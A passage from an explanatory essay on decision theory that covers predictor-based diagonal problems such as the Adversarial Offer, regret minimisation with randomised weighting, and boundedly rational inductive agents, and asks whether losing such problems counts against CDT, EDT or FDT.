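The argument about simulation fails if the man is a deterministic program. If deliberation leaves the program indifferent between the two cities, it still has to return one of them, perhaps by alphabetical order, and an exact copy will return the same one. The program may be unable to know its choice while it is deliberating, but a predictor can learn it by letting the copy finish. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, find it unsatisfactory to reply that a predictable agent is not really following CDT, because then no deterministic program with known source code could follow the theory. Lu would be right if the final step used random bits that Death couldn't copy, but then the man would already have, for free, a coin that Death can't predict.

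Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of past penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's muscles and face during the run-up. Everyone, including a CDT agent, should use the gadget, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading the kick. In the second case, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is pointless in this case, and that people who would buy Ahmed's coin are confusing the second case with the first.

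This comparison depends on whether one accepts the 99% figure. If the goalkeeper really is that accurate with his eyes shut, kickers without the gadget score once in a hundred attempts and kickers with it score half the time, an improvement that seems worth a small scar. A reader who would leave the gadget alone may not believe the goalkeeper is that accurate. Lu anticipates this doubt and replies that Death's skill is just as strange. That is a reason to distrust our intuitions about both cases, but not a reason to refuse to randomise if the skill is real.

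Lu concedes that CDT agents do badly if Death can predict them and they can't randomise. Lu attributes this to their unfortunate situation, because a theory of rational choice can only advise people how to choose among the options available to them.

### The Adversarial Offer

Lu's defence is weaker when the agent can decline to play, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer*. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no randomising device whose output she can't predict.

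| Seller's forecast | B1 contains | B2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes B1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes B2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities that a CDT buyer gives to these forecasts, in the order of the table. B1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and B2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ sum to 1, the boxes' probabilities of being full add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, while declining is worth $0, so the buyer buys a box.

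| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₀ | CDT's value for B1 | CDT's value for B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −$0.40 | +$1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +$1.40 | +$1.40 |

The box he buys is full only if the seller was wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. Once he has paid, he agrees with this figure, because he knows which box he took and updates his beliefs about the forecast. EDT makes the same update for each box before he chooses, so it values either purchase at −$0.25 and advises him to decline. FDT also advises him to decline.

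Ratifiability does not help either, because no option is ratifiable. A buyer who knew that he would take B1 would think B2 at least 75% likely to be full and would prefer it. Likewise, if he knew that he would take B2, he would prefer B1. If he knew that he would decline, he would think each box at least 75% likely to be full and would want to buy one, for an expected gain of at least $1.25.

The argument against CDT needs four premises:

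1. The seller can predict a CDT buyer better than chance.
2. The buyer cannot choose in a way that she can't foresee.
3. A CDT buyer has a single probability for each forecast, and does not revise it to fit the act under consideration.
4. A rational buyer does not accept an average loss when he could leave with nothing lost.

### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

A CDT buyer always takes a box, so the seller could guess which one correctly half the time by tossing a coin. If she does any better than that, even if she is right less than 75% of the time, she can adjust the prize to make a profit. At 55% accuracy, for example, she could put $2.10 in the box that she expects him to leave. The buyer would still expect to gain at least $0.05, but would lose about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people are unpredictable enough to avoid such losses. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors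 program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

A buyer with a fair coin that the seller can't predict would gain at least $0.50 on average by tossing it to choose his box. But CDT never gives him a reason to toss it. CDT permits the toss only when he values the boxes equally, and it then also permits him to take B1 because that box comes first, so some CDT agents would never randomise.

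The seller can also discourage the buyer from tossing a coin. Suppose she watches him and empties both boxes if she sees him use one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT buyer chooses a box without it and loses $0.25 on average, as before. This deterrent can fail if, instead of watching, she predicts whether he will randomise and leaves both boxes empty if she expects him to. The buyer may then believe that both boxes are probably empty, and CDT would allow him to decline the offer.

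### From an average loss to a certain one

A defender of CDT may question whether an average loss counts against the theory, since CDT and EDT disagree about how an agent should calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the offer into a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday.

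On Monday, a CDT buyer treats his own choice on Tuesday as an uncertain event. Like any observer, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid this and is certain to lose that amount, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The buyer might reply that CDT often has good reason to give different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would take both boxes afterwards. When both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would likewise commit to one-boxing beforehand but takes both boxes once it sees that they are full. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in these cases the agent either loses its causal influence over the opaque box when the examination ends or learns what the boxes hold. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because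 the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer changes his mind only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

Philosophers had also described a case in which CDT turns down a sure gain. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells imagine a predictor called the Frustrater, who offers an envelope containing $40 and two boxes that together contain $100. If he predicts that the player will take one box, he puts all $100 in the other, and if he predicts the envelope, he puts $50 in each. A CDT player always values at least one box at $50 or more, and so never takes the envelope. Against a reliable Frustrater, however, players who take a box usually get nothing. The main difference from the Adversarial Offer is that nobody loses money. In "An argument against causal decision theory" (2021), Spencer argues more generally that rational preferences satisfy what he calls the Guaranteed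 Principle, and that CDT agents' preferences violate it.

### Repairing CDT

Some changes to CDT would avoid part of the loss without giving up two-boxing. Under *policy-CDT*, the agent follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. On Monday, refusing both offers is better than paying the fee, whatever the boxes contain, so the buyer keeps his $0.20. But in the plain Adversarial Offer, which has only one decision, an agent using policy-CDT still buys a box.

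Policy-CDT's advice also depends on irrelevant events. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor examines the agent, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. Its first decision came before the examination, so policy-CDT advises one-boxing. If there had been no peppermint decision, policy-CDT would advise two-boxing.

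Another approach gives up the third premise by changing how the buyer represents uncertainty. He could hold a set of probability distributions, one under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is, and judge each act by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for it. If each box has only a 25% chance of being full under its worst distribution, buying either is worth −$0.25 and he declines. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. This seems the most promising repair for someone who wants to keep two-boxing, but it replaces expected utility maximisation with a more cautious rule that would need its own defence.

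### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

All these arguments use probabilities, but an agent that knows everything relevant about the problem can also get into difficulty. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show this with a choice between two acts, *a*₀ and *a*₁. *a*₀ pays 1/2 for certain. *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses *a*₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

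| The program chooses | *a*₀ pays | *a*₁ pays | Act with the higher payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₀ | 1/2 | 1 | *a*₁ |
| *a*₁ | 1/2 | 0 | *a*₀ |

No deterministic agent can know both payoffs and choose the higher one. Suppose an agent does. It must choose either *a*₀ or *a*₁, and both lead to a contradiction. If it chooses *a*₀, then *a*₁ pays 1, and since the agent knows this, it chooses *a*₁ instead. If it chooses *a*₁, then *a*₁ pays 0, and since the agent knows this, it chooses *a*₀ instead.

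The problem is consistent, since a programmer can write a program that always returns *a*₀, run it, and give it a payoff of 1/2. The proof rules out a certain combination of abilities, so anyone who designs an agent for this problem has to give up at least one of them. The agent could be uncertain about its own act, and therefore about the payoff of *a*₁. It could use independent random bits, so that its program no longer determines a single choice. Or it could know both payoffs and still choose the lower one.

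Oesterheld and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a theory that defines a reward only for the act the agent takes. An agent that takes *a*₀ gets 1/2 and one that takes *a*₁ gets 0. The table also lists a reward of 1 for *a*₁, but no agent that runs the program ever receives it.

### How EDT and FDT avoid the reversal

EDT gives a similar answer by conditioning on each act. Given that the agent takes *a*₀, it receives 1/2. Given that it takes *a*₁, its program chose *a*₁, so it receives 0. Under FDT, if the decision function returns *a*₁, the predictor's run does too, so the payoff is again 0. Both theories recommend *a*₀, and the recommendation is stable. Becoming nearly certain of taking *a*₀ does not raise the agent's estimate for *a*₁, because that estimate already assumes that the forecast would be *a*₁.

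Both methods are harder to apply when the agent is completely certain of what it will do. If an EDT agent gives *a*₁ a probability of zero, it cannot condition on *a*₁, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation it ignores that act. This is harmless here, but an EDT agent that was certain of a bad act would stick to it for the same reason. An FDT agent has to ask what would follow if a fixed function returned something that it does not return, which is like asking what would follow if a false statement of arithmetic were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of such reasoning, and that the agent has to be given a map of what depends on its function along with the problem.

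### Do they ignore a real gain?

Once a program has settled on *a*₀, the forecast is *a*₀, and *a*₁ would yield 1 to anyone whose act differed from the forecast. Similarly, in the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who declines turns down two boxes that each cost $1 and are each at least 75% likely to hold $3. If he bought one by an accident that the seller could not have foreseen, he would gain at least $1.25 on average. A CDT theorist can fairly complain that EDT and FDT advise the buyer to decline even though he knows the money is probably there.

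But a deterministic program can't collect it, because everything that determines its act makes it return *a*₀. *Decision-making under determinism*, an online essay about Ahmed's arguments, describes the general problem. Under CDT, an agent holds fixed whatever its choice does not cause, including the distant past and the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, those facts settle the choice, so the agent cannot hold them all fixed while imagining a different choice.

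Causal theorists therefore need to explain which facts may change. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed has found cases that support EDT, and looks for an account that fits both. He ranks an act by the probability of a good outcome in possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything the decision does not causally affect is the same as in the actual world. If the agent is a deterministic program, any world where it acts differently must also differ in the program's code, state or input.

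Yudkowsky and Soares instead let the forecast vary with the act. They compare holding it fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows a different answer to the same sum. They also deny that CDT can settle the matter by showing that *a*₁ is better when the forecast is fixed, because each theory has its own notion of what to hold fixed when judging whether one act "dominates" another. For the same reason, FDT cannot refute CDT merely by using its own suppositions. The results for agents that pursue the gain are better evidence. Every deterministic program that returns *a*₁ receives 0, and people who buy a box lose $0.25 on average.

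The agent can get some of the gain if its two runs can draw independent random bits. Suppose each run of the Simplified Adversarial Offer takes *a*₀ with probability *p*. The agent's average payoff is *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 3/4, where it is 9/16. An EDT or FDT agent will choose this mixture if it can, and earns 1/16 more than by always taking *a*₀. A CDT agent would not stay at *p* = 3/4, because it would then value *a*₁ at 3/4 and *a*₀ at 1/2. Its only equilibrium is at *p* = 1/2, where it earns 1/2 on average, the same as a program that always returns *a*₀.

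## Repeated diagonal problems and learning agents

A predictor that knows an agent's learning method can make the agent lose every round of a repeated diagonal problem if the method is deterministic. The agent can see which act the predictor penalised and learn from it, but the predictor can copy the record of earlier rounds along with the rest of the agent's stored state and run the same method to predict the next act.

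### A sequence that defeats a forecaster

The simplest learner to defeat is a forecaster that guesses the next bit of a sequence from the bits it has already seen. If the forecaster is deterministic and always produces a guess, some sequence makes every guess wrong. The first bit is the opposite of what the forecaster guesses before seeing any bits, and each later bit is the opposite of what it guesses after seeing the bits so far.

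Suppose the forecaster guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The first five rounds are:

| Round | Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster is wrong every time, even though the sequence only alternates. A second forecaster, which guesses 1 first and then always guesses the opposite of the previous bit, gets the whole sequence right. Applied to the second forecaster, the same construction produces a sequence of all 0s, which the second forecaster gets entirely wrong and the first gets entirely right.

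A player in a diagonal problem loses when its act matches the prediction, whereas a forecaster loses when its guess is wrong. With two acts, the problems differ only in their labels, because the player is in effect guessing which act will be safe.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence that defeats a forecaster is hardly more complex than the forecaster, because its program only has to run the forecaster and reverse each guess. Every simple forecaster therefore fails completely on some simple sequence, and a forecaster that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence up to some level of complexity must be at least about that complex.

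Guessing randomly helps a forecaster, but a program can still keep it from being right more than about half the time. Legg notes that the program can estimate the forecaster's probabilities by simulation and always choose the bit the forecaster is less likely to guess.

### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2017), Putnam thought Carnap was looking for an "optimum" or "universal" learning machine, and set out to prove that no such machine could exist.

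Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of the proof for forecasters that assign a probability to each possible next bit. It shows that no forecaster can meet both of these conditions:

1. On every sequence that a program could generate, its probabilities eventually converge on the correct bits.
2. A program can calculate its probabilities.

If a forecaster meets the second condition, a program can run it and generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most 0.5. The forecaster never gives the true next bit of this sequence a probability above 0.5, so it fails the first condition. Putnam's original proof followed Gödel's and was more involved.

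A forecaster can meet the first condition if it gives up the second. One way is to average the forecasts of all computable forecasters, starting each with some positive weight and increasing the weights of those that do well. Sterkenburg penalises each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The average's total penalty exceeds that of any forecaster in the pool by at most a constant that depends on that forecaster's starting weight. With logarithms to base 2, the constant is 10 for a forecaster with a starting weight of 1/1024, however long the sequence.

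Putnam's argument shows that no program can calculate this average, although it seems to be the universal learner that Carnap wanted. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a similar average and has the same limitation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also applies the argument to approximations, pointing out that any computable approximation must give probability zero to some computable sequence.

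### Regret

Since every deterministic forecaster has a sequence on which it is always wrong, the number of mistakes alone cannot show which forecaster is better. Over the 32 possible sequences of five bits, any deterministic forecaster averages 2.5 mistakes, getting one sequence entirely right and one entirely wrong. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016), in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning*, show that the average error rate is one half for sequences of any length, and for randomised forecasters too. A forecaster with an error rate below one half on some sequences must therefore have a rate above one half on others.

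Suppose we specify an error rate for each sequence of *n* bits, and changing one bit never changes the rate by more than 1/*n*. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that some forecaster achieves exactly these rates if and only if they average one half over all sequences, so lower rates on some sequences require higher rates on others. A randomised forecaster can therefore nearly match the better of two constant guesses on every sequence. If 30% of the bits turn out to be 1s, its expected error rate is about 30%, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. No deterministic forecaster can do this, because on its worst sequence it is wrong every time, while the better constant guess is wrong at most half the time.

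Learning theorists measure this kind of shortfall by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed act on the same rounds. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour explain the idea with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm and later finds that some simple policy would have done much better. A learner does well by this standard if its average regret per round approaches zero.

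A deterministic learner cannot guarantee this. With two acts and *T* rounds, the proof goes as follows:

1. In each round, the adversary runs the learner's program to find its next act. That act costs 1 and the other costs nothing.
2. After *T* rounds, the learner has lost *T*.
3. The learner must have taken one of the two acts in at most half of the rounds. That act cost 1 only in those rounds, so always taking it would have cost at most *T*/2.
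4. The learner's regret is therefore at least *T*/2, or half a point per round.

In the five-round example, the forecaster makes five mistakes and a constant guess of 1 makes two, so the regret is 3. With *N* acts, the best fixed act loses at most *T*/*N*, so the regret is at least *T*(1 − 1/*N*). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that the adversary can fix all the costs in advance, because it knows what a deterministic algorithm will do.

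In a diagonal problem, measuring regret "on the same rounds" means comparing the learner with an agent that faces the penalties the learner's own program produced, as in the named-rule version. This leaves out what would happen in the own-copy version, where an agent that switched to Always-left would change the predictor's forecasts and still lose every round.

### Randomised weighting of acts

A learner that randomises can bring its average regret down to zero. Blum and Mansour describe the Randomized Weighted Majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth devised. When each act costs either 0 or 1, it works like this:

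1. Give each of the *N* acts a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an act at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of every act that cost 1 by 1 − η, where η is a small number such as 0.01.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

The same method can combine the advice of several forecasters, or "experts", by giving weights to them instead of to acts.

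The proof that it works follows the total weight. Let *Fₜ* be the learner's expected loss in round *t*, which is the share of the total weight on acts that cost 1 in that round. Those acts lose a fraction η of their weight, so the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − η*Fₜ*. If the best act loses *L*\* over the whole game, it finishes with a weight of (1 − η) raised to the power *L*\*. The total weight is at least this large, which gives:

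(1 − η)^*L*\* ≤ *N*(1 − η*F*₁)(1 − η*F*₂)…(1 − η*F_T*)

A large expected loss would make the right-hand side too small. For η ≤ 1/2, taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected loss is at most (1 + η)*L*\* + (ln *N*)/η. If *T* is large enough and η = √((ln *N*)/*T*), the expected regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). This bound grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

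| Rounds, with two acts | Regret an adversary can force on a deterministic learner | Limit on the randomised learner's expected regret | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least 50 | 16.7 | 0.167 |
| 10,000 | At least 5,000 | 167 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | At least 500,000 | 1,665 | 0.002 |

The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the learner's probabilities in every round. Suppose η is 0.01 and the adversary always penalises the more likely act, or left if both are equally likely. In the first round, the learner loses 0.5 on average. Left's weight then falls to 0.99, so the learner goes right with probability 0.5025. The adversary penalises right, which makes the weights equal again. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 5,013 on average, while always going left or always going right would have lost 5,000.

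The learner also does well in the repeated own-copy problem if its copy has the same weights but makes its own random draw. With two acts and a penalty of 1, exactly one act incurs the penalty in each round, so the better fixed act incurs it in at most half the rounds. The learner's average loss therefore approaches one half, the lowest average possible when two independent draws use the same probabilities.

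### What the adversary must not see

These guarantees fail if the adversary can see the current random draw before it sets the costs. It can then penalise whichever act the learner has drawn, as if the learner were deterministic. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) distinguishes adversaries according to what they know about the learner's draws:

| Adversary knows the algorithm and | Effect on a randomised learner |
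|---|---|
| None of its draws | Average regret can approach zero |
| All its past draws | Average regret can approach zero |
| All its past draws and the current one | Adversary can force regret proportional to the number of rounds |

A predictor that runs a copy with the same seed belongs in the last row, and one that has read every earlier act but cannot foresee the next draw belongs in the middle row. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that Hedge, a close relative of the weighting algorithm above, keeps its guarantee against an adversary that responds to past draws. If the adversary can also choose when the game ends, past draws help it slightly, and it can force regret of order √(*T* log log *T*), where *T* is now the round in which it stops.

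Some learners can avoid randomising by averaging their acts. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) describes a deterministic version of the weighting algorithm that outputs a weighted average of the experts' predictions. It makes no random draw, so an adversary can't gain an advantage by seeing one. An investor could use such a method to split money between two funds. But a player who has to go left or right can't average the two, and must either randomise or let its program settle on one act.

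### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard for learning that a deterministic agent can meet. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, *a*₀ pays 1/2 for certain, and *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent always has high regret in this problem because, whichever act it chooses, the other would have paid 1/2 more. Their theory avoids this difficulty by using only the rewards that the agent actually receives.

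It also drops the assumption of *logical omniscience*, under which a rational agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, including what its own program will do. Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly. An agent that cannot do this needs some reason to take the 0.6.

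The theory describes a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, which faces a series of decision problems. In each round, it chooses an act, estimates the act's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis recommends an act and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than its estimate. To *test* a hypothesis, the agent has to take the recommended act. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

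A BRIA must meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis enough for the record to fall without limit.

An agent that always estimates zero would meet the first requirement but violate coverage, because it would reject hypotheses that deliver what they promise. The agent has to raise its estimates to match any promise that hypotheses reliably keep, and then earn enough to justify those estimates.

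Promises are necessary because an agent that simply follows whichever hypothesis has earned more in tests can go wrong. Suppose the agent chooses a number from a list in each round and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first hypothesis only on lists of small numbers, it may conclude that the second is better. A promise can depend on the list, so the first hypothesis can promise exactly the largest number on each one. Oesterheld and colleagues add that for any deterministic schedule of tests without promises, some series of problems makes the comparison misleading.

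### The auction

To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is lower.
2. The agent takes the act that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

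Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, but the average amount that the agent hands out per round must approach zero. One suitable scheme gives hypothesis *i* an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. After 10,000 rounds, all the hypotheses together have received about 16, or 0.0016 per round.

The auction ensures no overestimation because a hypothesis can pay for a broken promise only with past rewards or its allowance. The agent's total overestimate is therefore at most the total allowance, which becomes negligible when averaged over the rounds. The auction also ensures coverage because a hypothesis that the agent stopped testing would accumulate enough allowance to bid its full promise, and would eventually win. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must therefore have lost all that allowance in tests.

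The diagonal argument applies to these agents too. If a BRIA could run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers, one of those hypotheses could run the agent, recommend an act that the agent doesn't take, and promise a reward of 1. Whenever the agent had an alternative and estimated a reward below 1, it would reject this hypothesis without ever testing it, and so fail the coverage requirement. The agent in the auction avoids this problem because it has slightly more computing time than any hypothesis it covers.

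### Learning to take the sure half

In the repeated Simplified Adversarial Offer, suppose a hypothesis always recommends *a*₀ and promises 1/2. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero however often the agent tests it. A BRIA can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and after the last rejection the agent's estimate is at least 1/2 in every round. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run. Taking *a*₁ always yields 0, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes *a*₀ must approach 100%.

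A small simulation, which is not in the paper, shows how often the agent tests the tempting alternative. Hypothesis 1 recommends *a*₀ and promises 1/2, while hypothesis 2 recommends *a*₁ and promises 1. With the allowance above and the first round's tie going to hypothesis 1, hypothesis 2 first saves enough to win in round 5. It bids everything it has, receives nothing and has to save again. It next wins in rounds 34 and 249, and wins only seven times in the first million rounds. The agent keeps testing *a*₁, but so rarely that the average reward lost per round to these tests approaches zero.

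The same reasoning covers any series of problems in which the agent can identify an act with a guaranteed payoff. In the long run, a BRIA earns at least the guaranteed amount on average, so nobody can keep extracting money from it if it can always decline. It also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that its choices generally match EDT's in such cases. These are long-run results, so an agent can still lose money in the early rounds.

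A BRIA is also as vulnerable as any other deterministic agent in the repeated own-copy problem. If the prize for differing from the copy is 1 and the list contains only left and right, the agent gets 0 whichever it chooses. It learns to estimate 0 and meets both requirements while losing every round. If the list also includes tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, the agent earns 1/2 on average by tossing it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA learns to earn at least the average payoff of such a lottery, so it learns to avoid half of the losses.

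Recent work has also tried to make learners robust to predictors by changing how they represent uncertainty. Infra-Bayesian learning replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions and optimises for the worst case among them, much like the cautious repair of CDT. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses Newcomb's problem in this setting and argues that CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent the causal structure of their environment.

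### Should a rational agent minimise regret?

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a learner with independent random bits can bring its average regret to zero, but they don't think rationality requires this. One of their reasons is that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation, and an agent might have no random bits that its predictor can't foresee. They argue that it would be odd for a theory of learning to depend on such situations being rare.

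Their other objection is that minimising regret can reduce what the agent earns. They give a version of Newcomb's problem in which *a*₁ corresponds to taking one box and *a*₂ to taking both. If the agent chooses *a*₁ with probability *p*, the payoffs are:

- *a*₁ pays 1/4 + *p*/2.
- *a*₂ pays *p*/4 more than *a*₁.

The agent's expected reward is 1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)/4. Always taking *a*₂ against the same payoffs would earn 1/4 + 3*p*/4, so the expected regret is *p*²/4. Both increase with *p*:

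| Probability of *a*₁ | *a*₁ pays | *a*₂ pays | Agent's expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always takes *a*₂ and earns 0.25, a third of what it would earn by always taking *a*₁. It has no regret because its own choices have made *a*₁ pay as little as *a*₂. If we change the problem so that *a*₂ pays exactly the same as *a*₁, regret is zero for every *p*, so an agent that earns 0.75 and one that earns 0.25 have the same regret.

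A similar loss occurs in the Simplified Adversarial Offer when the agent's two runs draw independently. The weighting algorithm stays close to the same even mixture as a CDT agent and earns about 1/2 per round. The best mixture takes *a*₀ three times in four and earns 9/16. However, it has a regret of 3/16 per round, because always taking *a*₁ against the same forecasts would earn 3/4.

A regret theorist could answer the first objection by pointing out that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, as Oesterheld and colleagues concede. To predict an agent that tries to be unpredictable, an adversary would need its source code, its exact machine state, and everything it reads from cameras and hardware random number generators. A standard that works in nearly all real situations may be more useful than one designed for the exceptions.

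The answer to the second objection depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. Regret holds the forecast fixed and varies the act, as CDT does. A two-boxer can therefore say that an agent that always takes *a*₁ gives up 0.25 in every round, and that its income is high only because the predictor is generous. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the agent should care about how much it ends up with.

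A regret theorist who agrees that the agent should take *a*₁ could change the comparison instead. *Policy regret* compares a learner's earnings with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start and the opponent had responded to it. Here, always taking *a*₁ earns 0.75 and always taking *a*₂ earns 0.25, so *a*₁ does better by this standard. But in the own-copy diagonal problem, a deterministic learner that loses every round has zero policy regret compared with Always-left and Always-right, because both would have lost every round too. To count those losses as regret, the theorist has to include tossing a coin among the comparison policies.

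## Does losing a diagonal problem count against a decision theory?

Regret and policy regret can give opposite verdicts on the same learner because they compare it with different alternatives. The choice of comparison matters just as much for whole decision theories. Diagonal problems seem to show that no deterministic rule is the best one:

1. The best decision theory would never lose to a rival on a fair problem.
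2. Diagonal problems are fair.
3. Every deterministic rule loses to some rival on a diagonal problem.
4. So no deterministic rule is the best decision theory.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the four-step proof supports the premise about deterministic rules. Anyone who still hopes for a best theory has to argue that diagonal problems are unfair, that even the best theory can lose a fair problem, or that the best theory randomises.

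### Why randomising may not be enough

A rule that chooses uniformly at random does as well as any rival, on average, in its own diagonal problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a problem that still defeats this rule. A player may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if XDT, the decision theory being tested, forbids taking it, and is otherwise empty. Every player knows this.

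| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT player gets | Best rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits either box, a player who tosses a coin between them earns $500 on average, while one who always takes the transparent box earns $1,000. An XDT player might also happen to take the transparent box, but XDT doesn't require it. Someone could amend XDT to require a specific choice in this problem, but Skalse points out that the amended theory would have its own diagonal problem.

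The argument assumes that XDT always permits at least one act, but a theory that accepts only ratifiable acts sometimes permits none. The argument still applies to theories whose recommendations depend on the agent's prior beliefs, because the contents of the boxes can depend on what XDT permits for an agent with those beliefs.

Randomising fails here because the contents of the opaque box depend on all the choices XDT permits, not on a single random draw. It fails in the ten-box problem for a similar reason. Kosoy's defence of random bits in *Identity and quining in UDT* covers problems where the payoff depends on one decision by XDT, so a defender of randomising rules also needs a reason not to count Skalse's problem against them.

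### What makes a problem fair

Any decision rule can win some problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. Causal decision theorists have complained that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way, in favour of people who irrationally take one box. To reply, Yudkowsky needed a definition that includes Newcomb's problem and excludes the alphabetical one.

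In 2010 he defined a problem as decision-determined if its mechanism, the full procedure for computing an agent's payoff, uses no fact about the agent except what the agent chooses, or is disposed to choose, in a decision it actually faces during the problem. The mechanism may use random numbers and facts about the surroundings, but not the agent's name, genes or program.

A record of past payoffs can't establish this. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day. If only people with that genotype have ever taken B, the length of illness in the record will seem to depend only on the vaccine, with a week for A and a month for B. Someone without that genotype who knows how the vaccines work should still take B.

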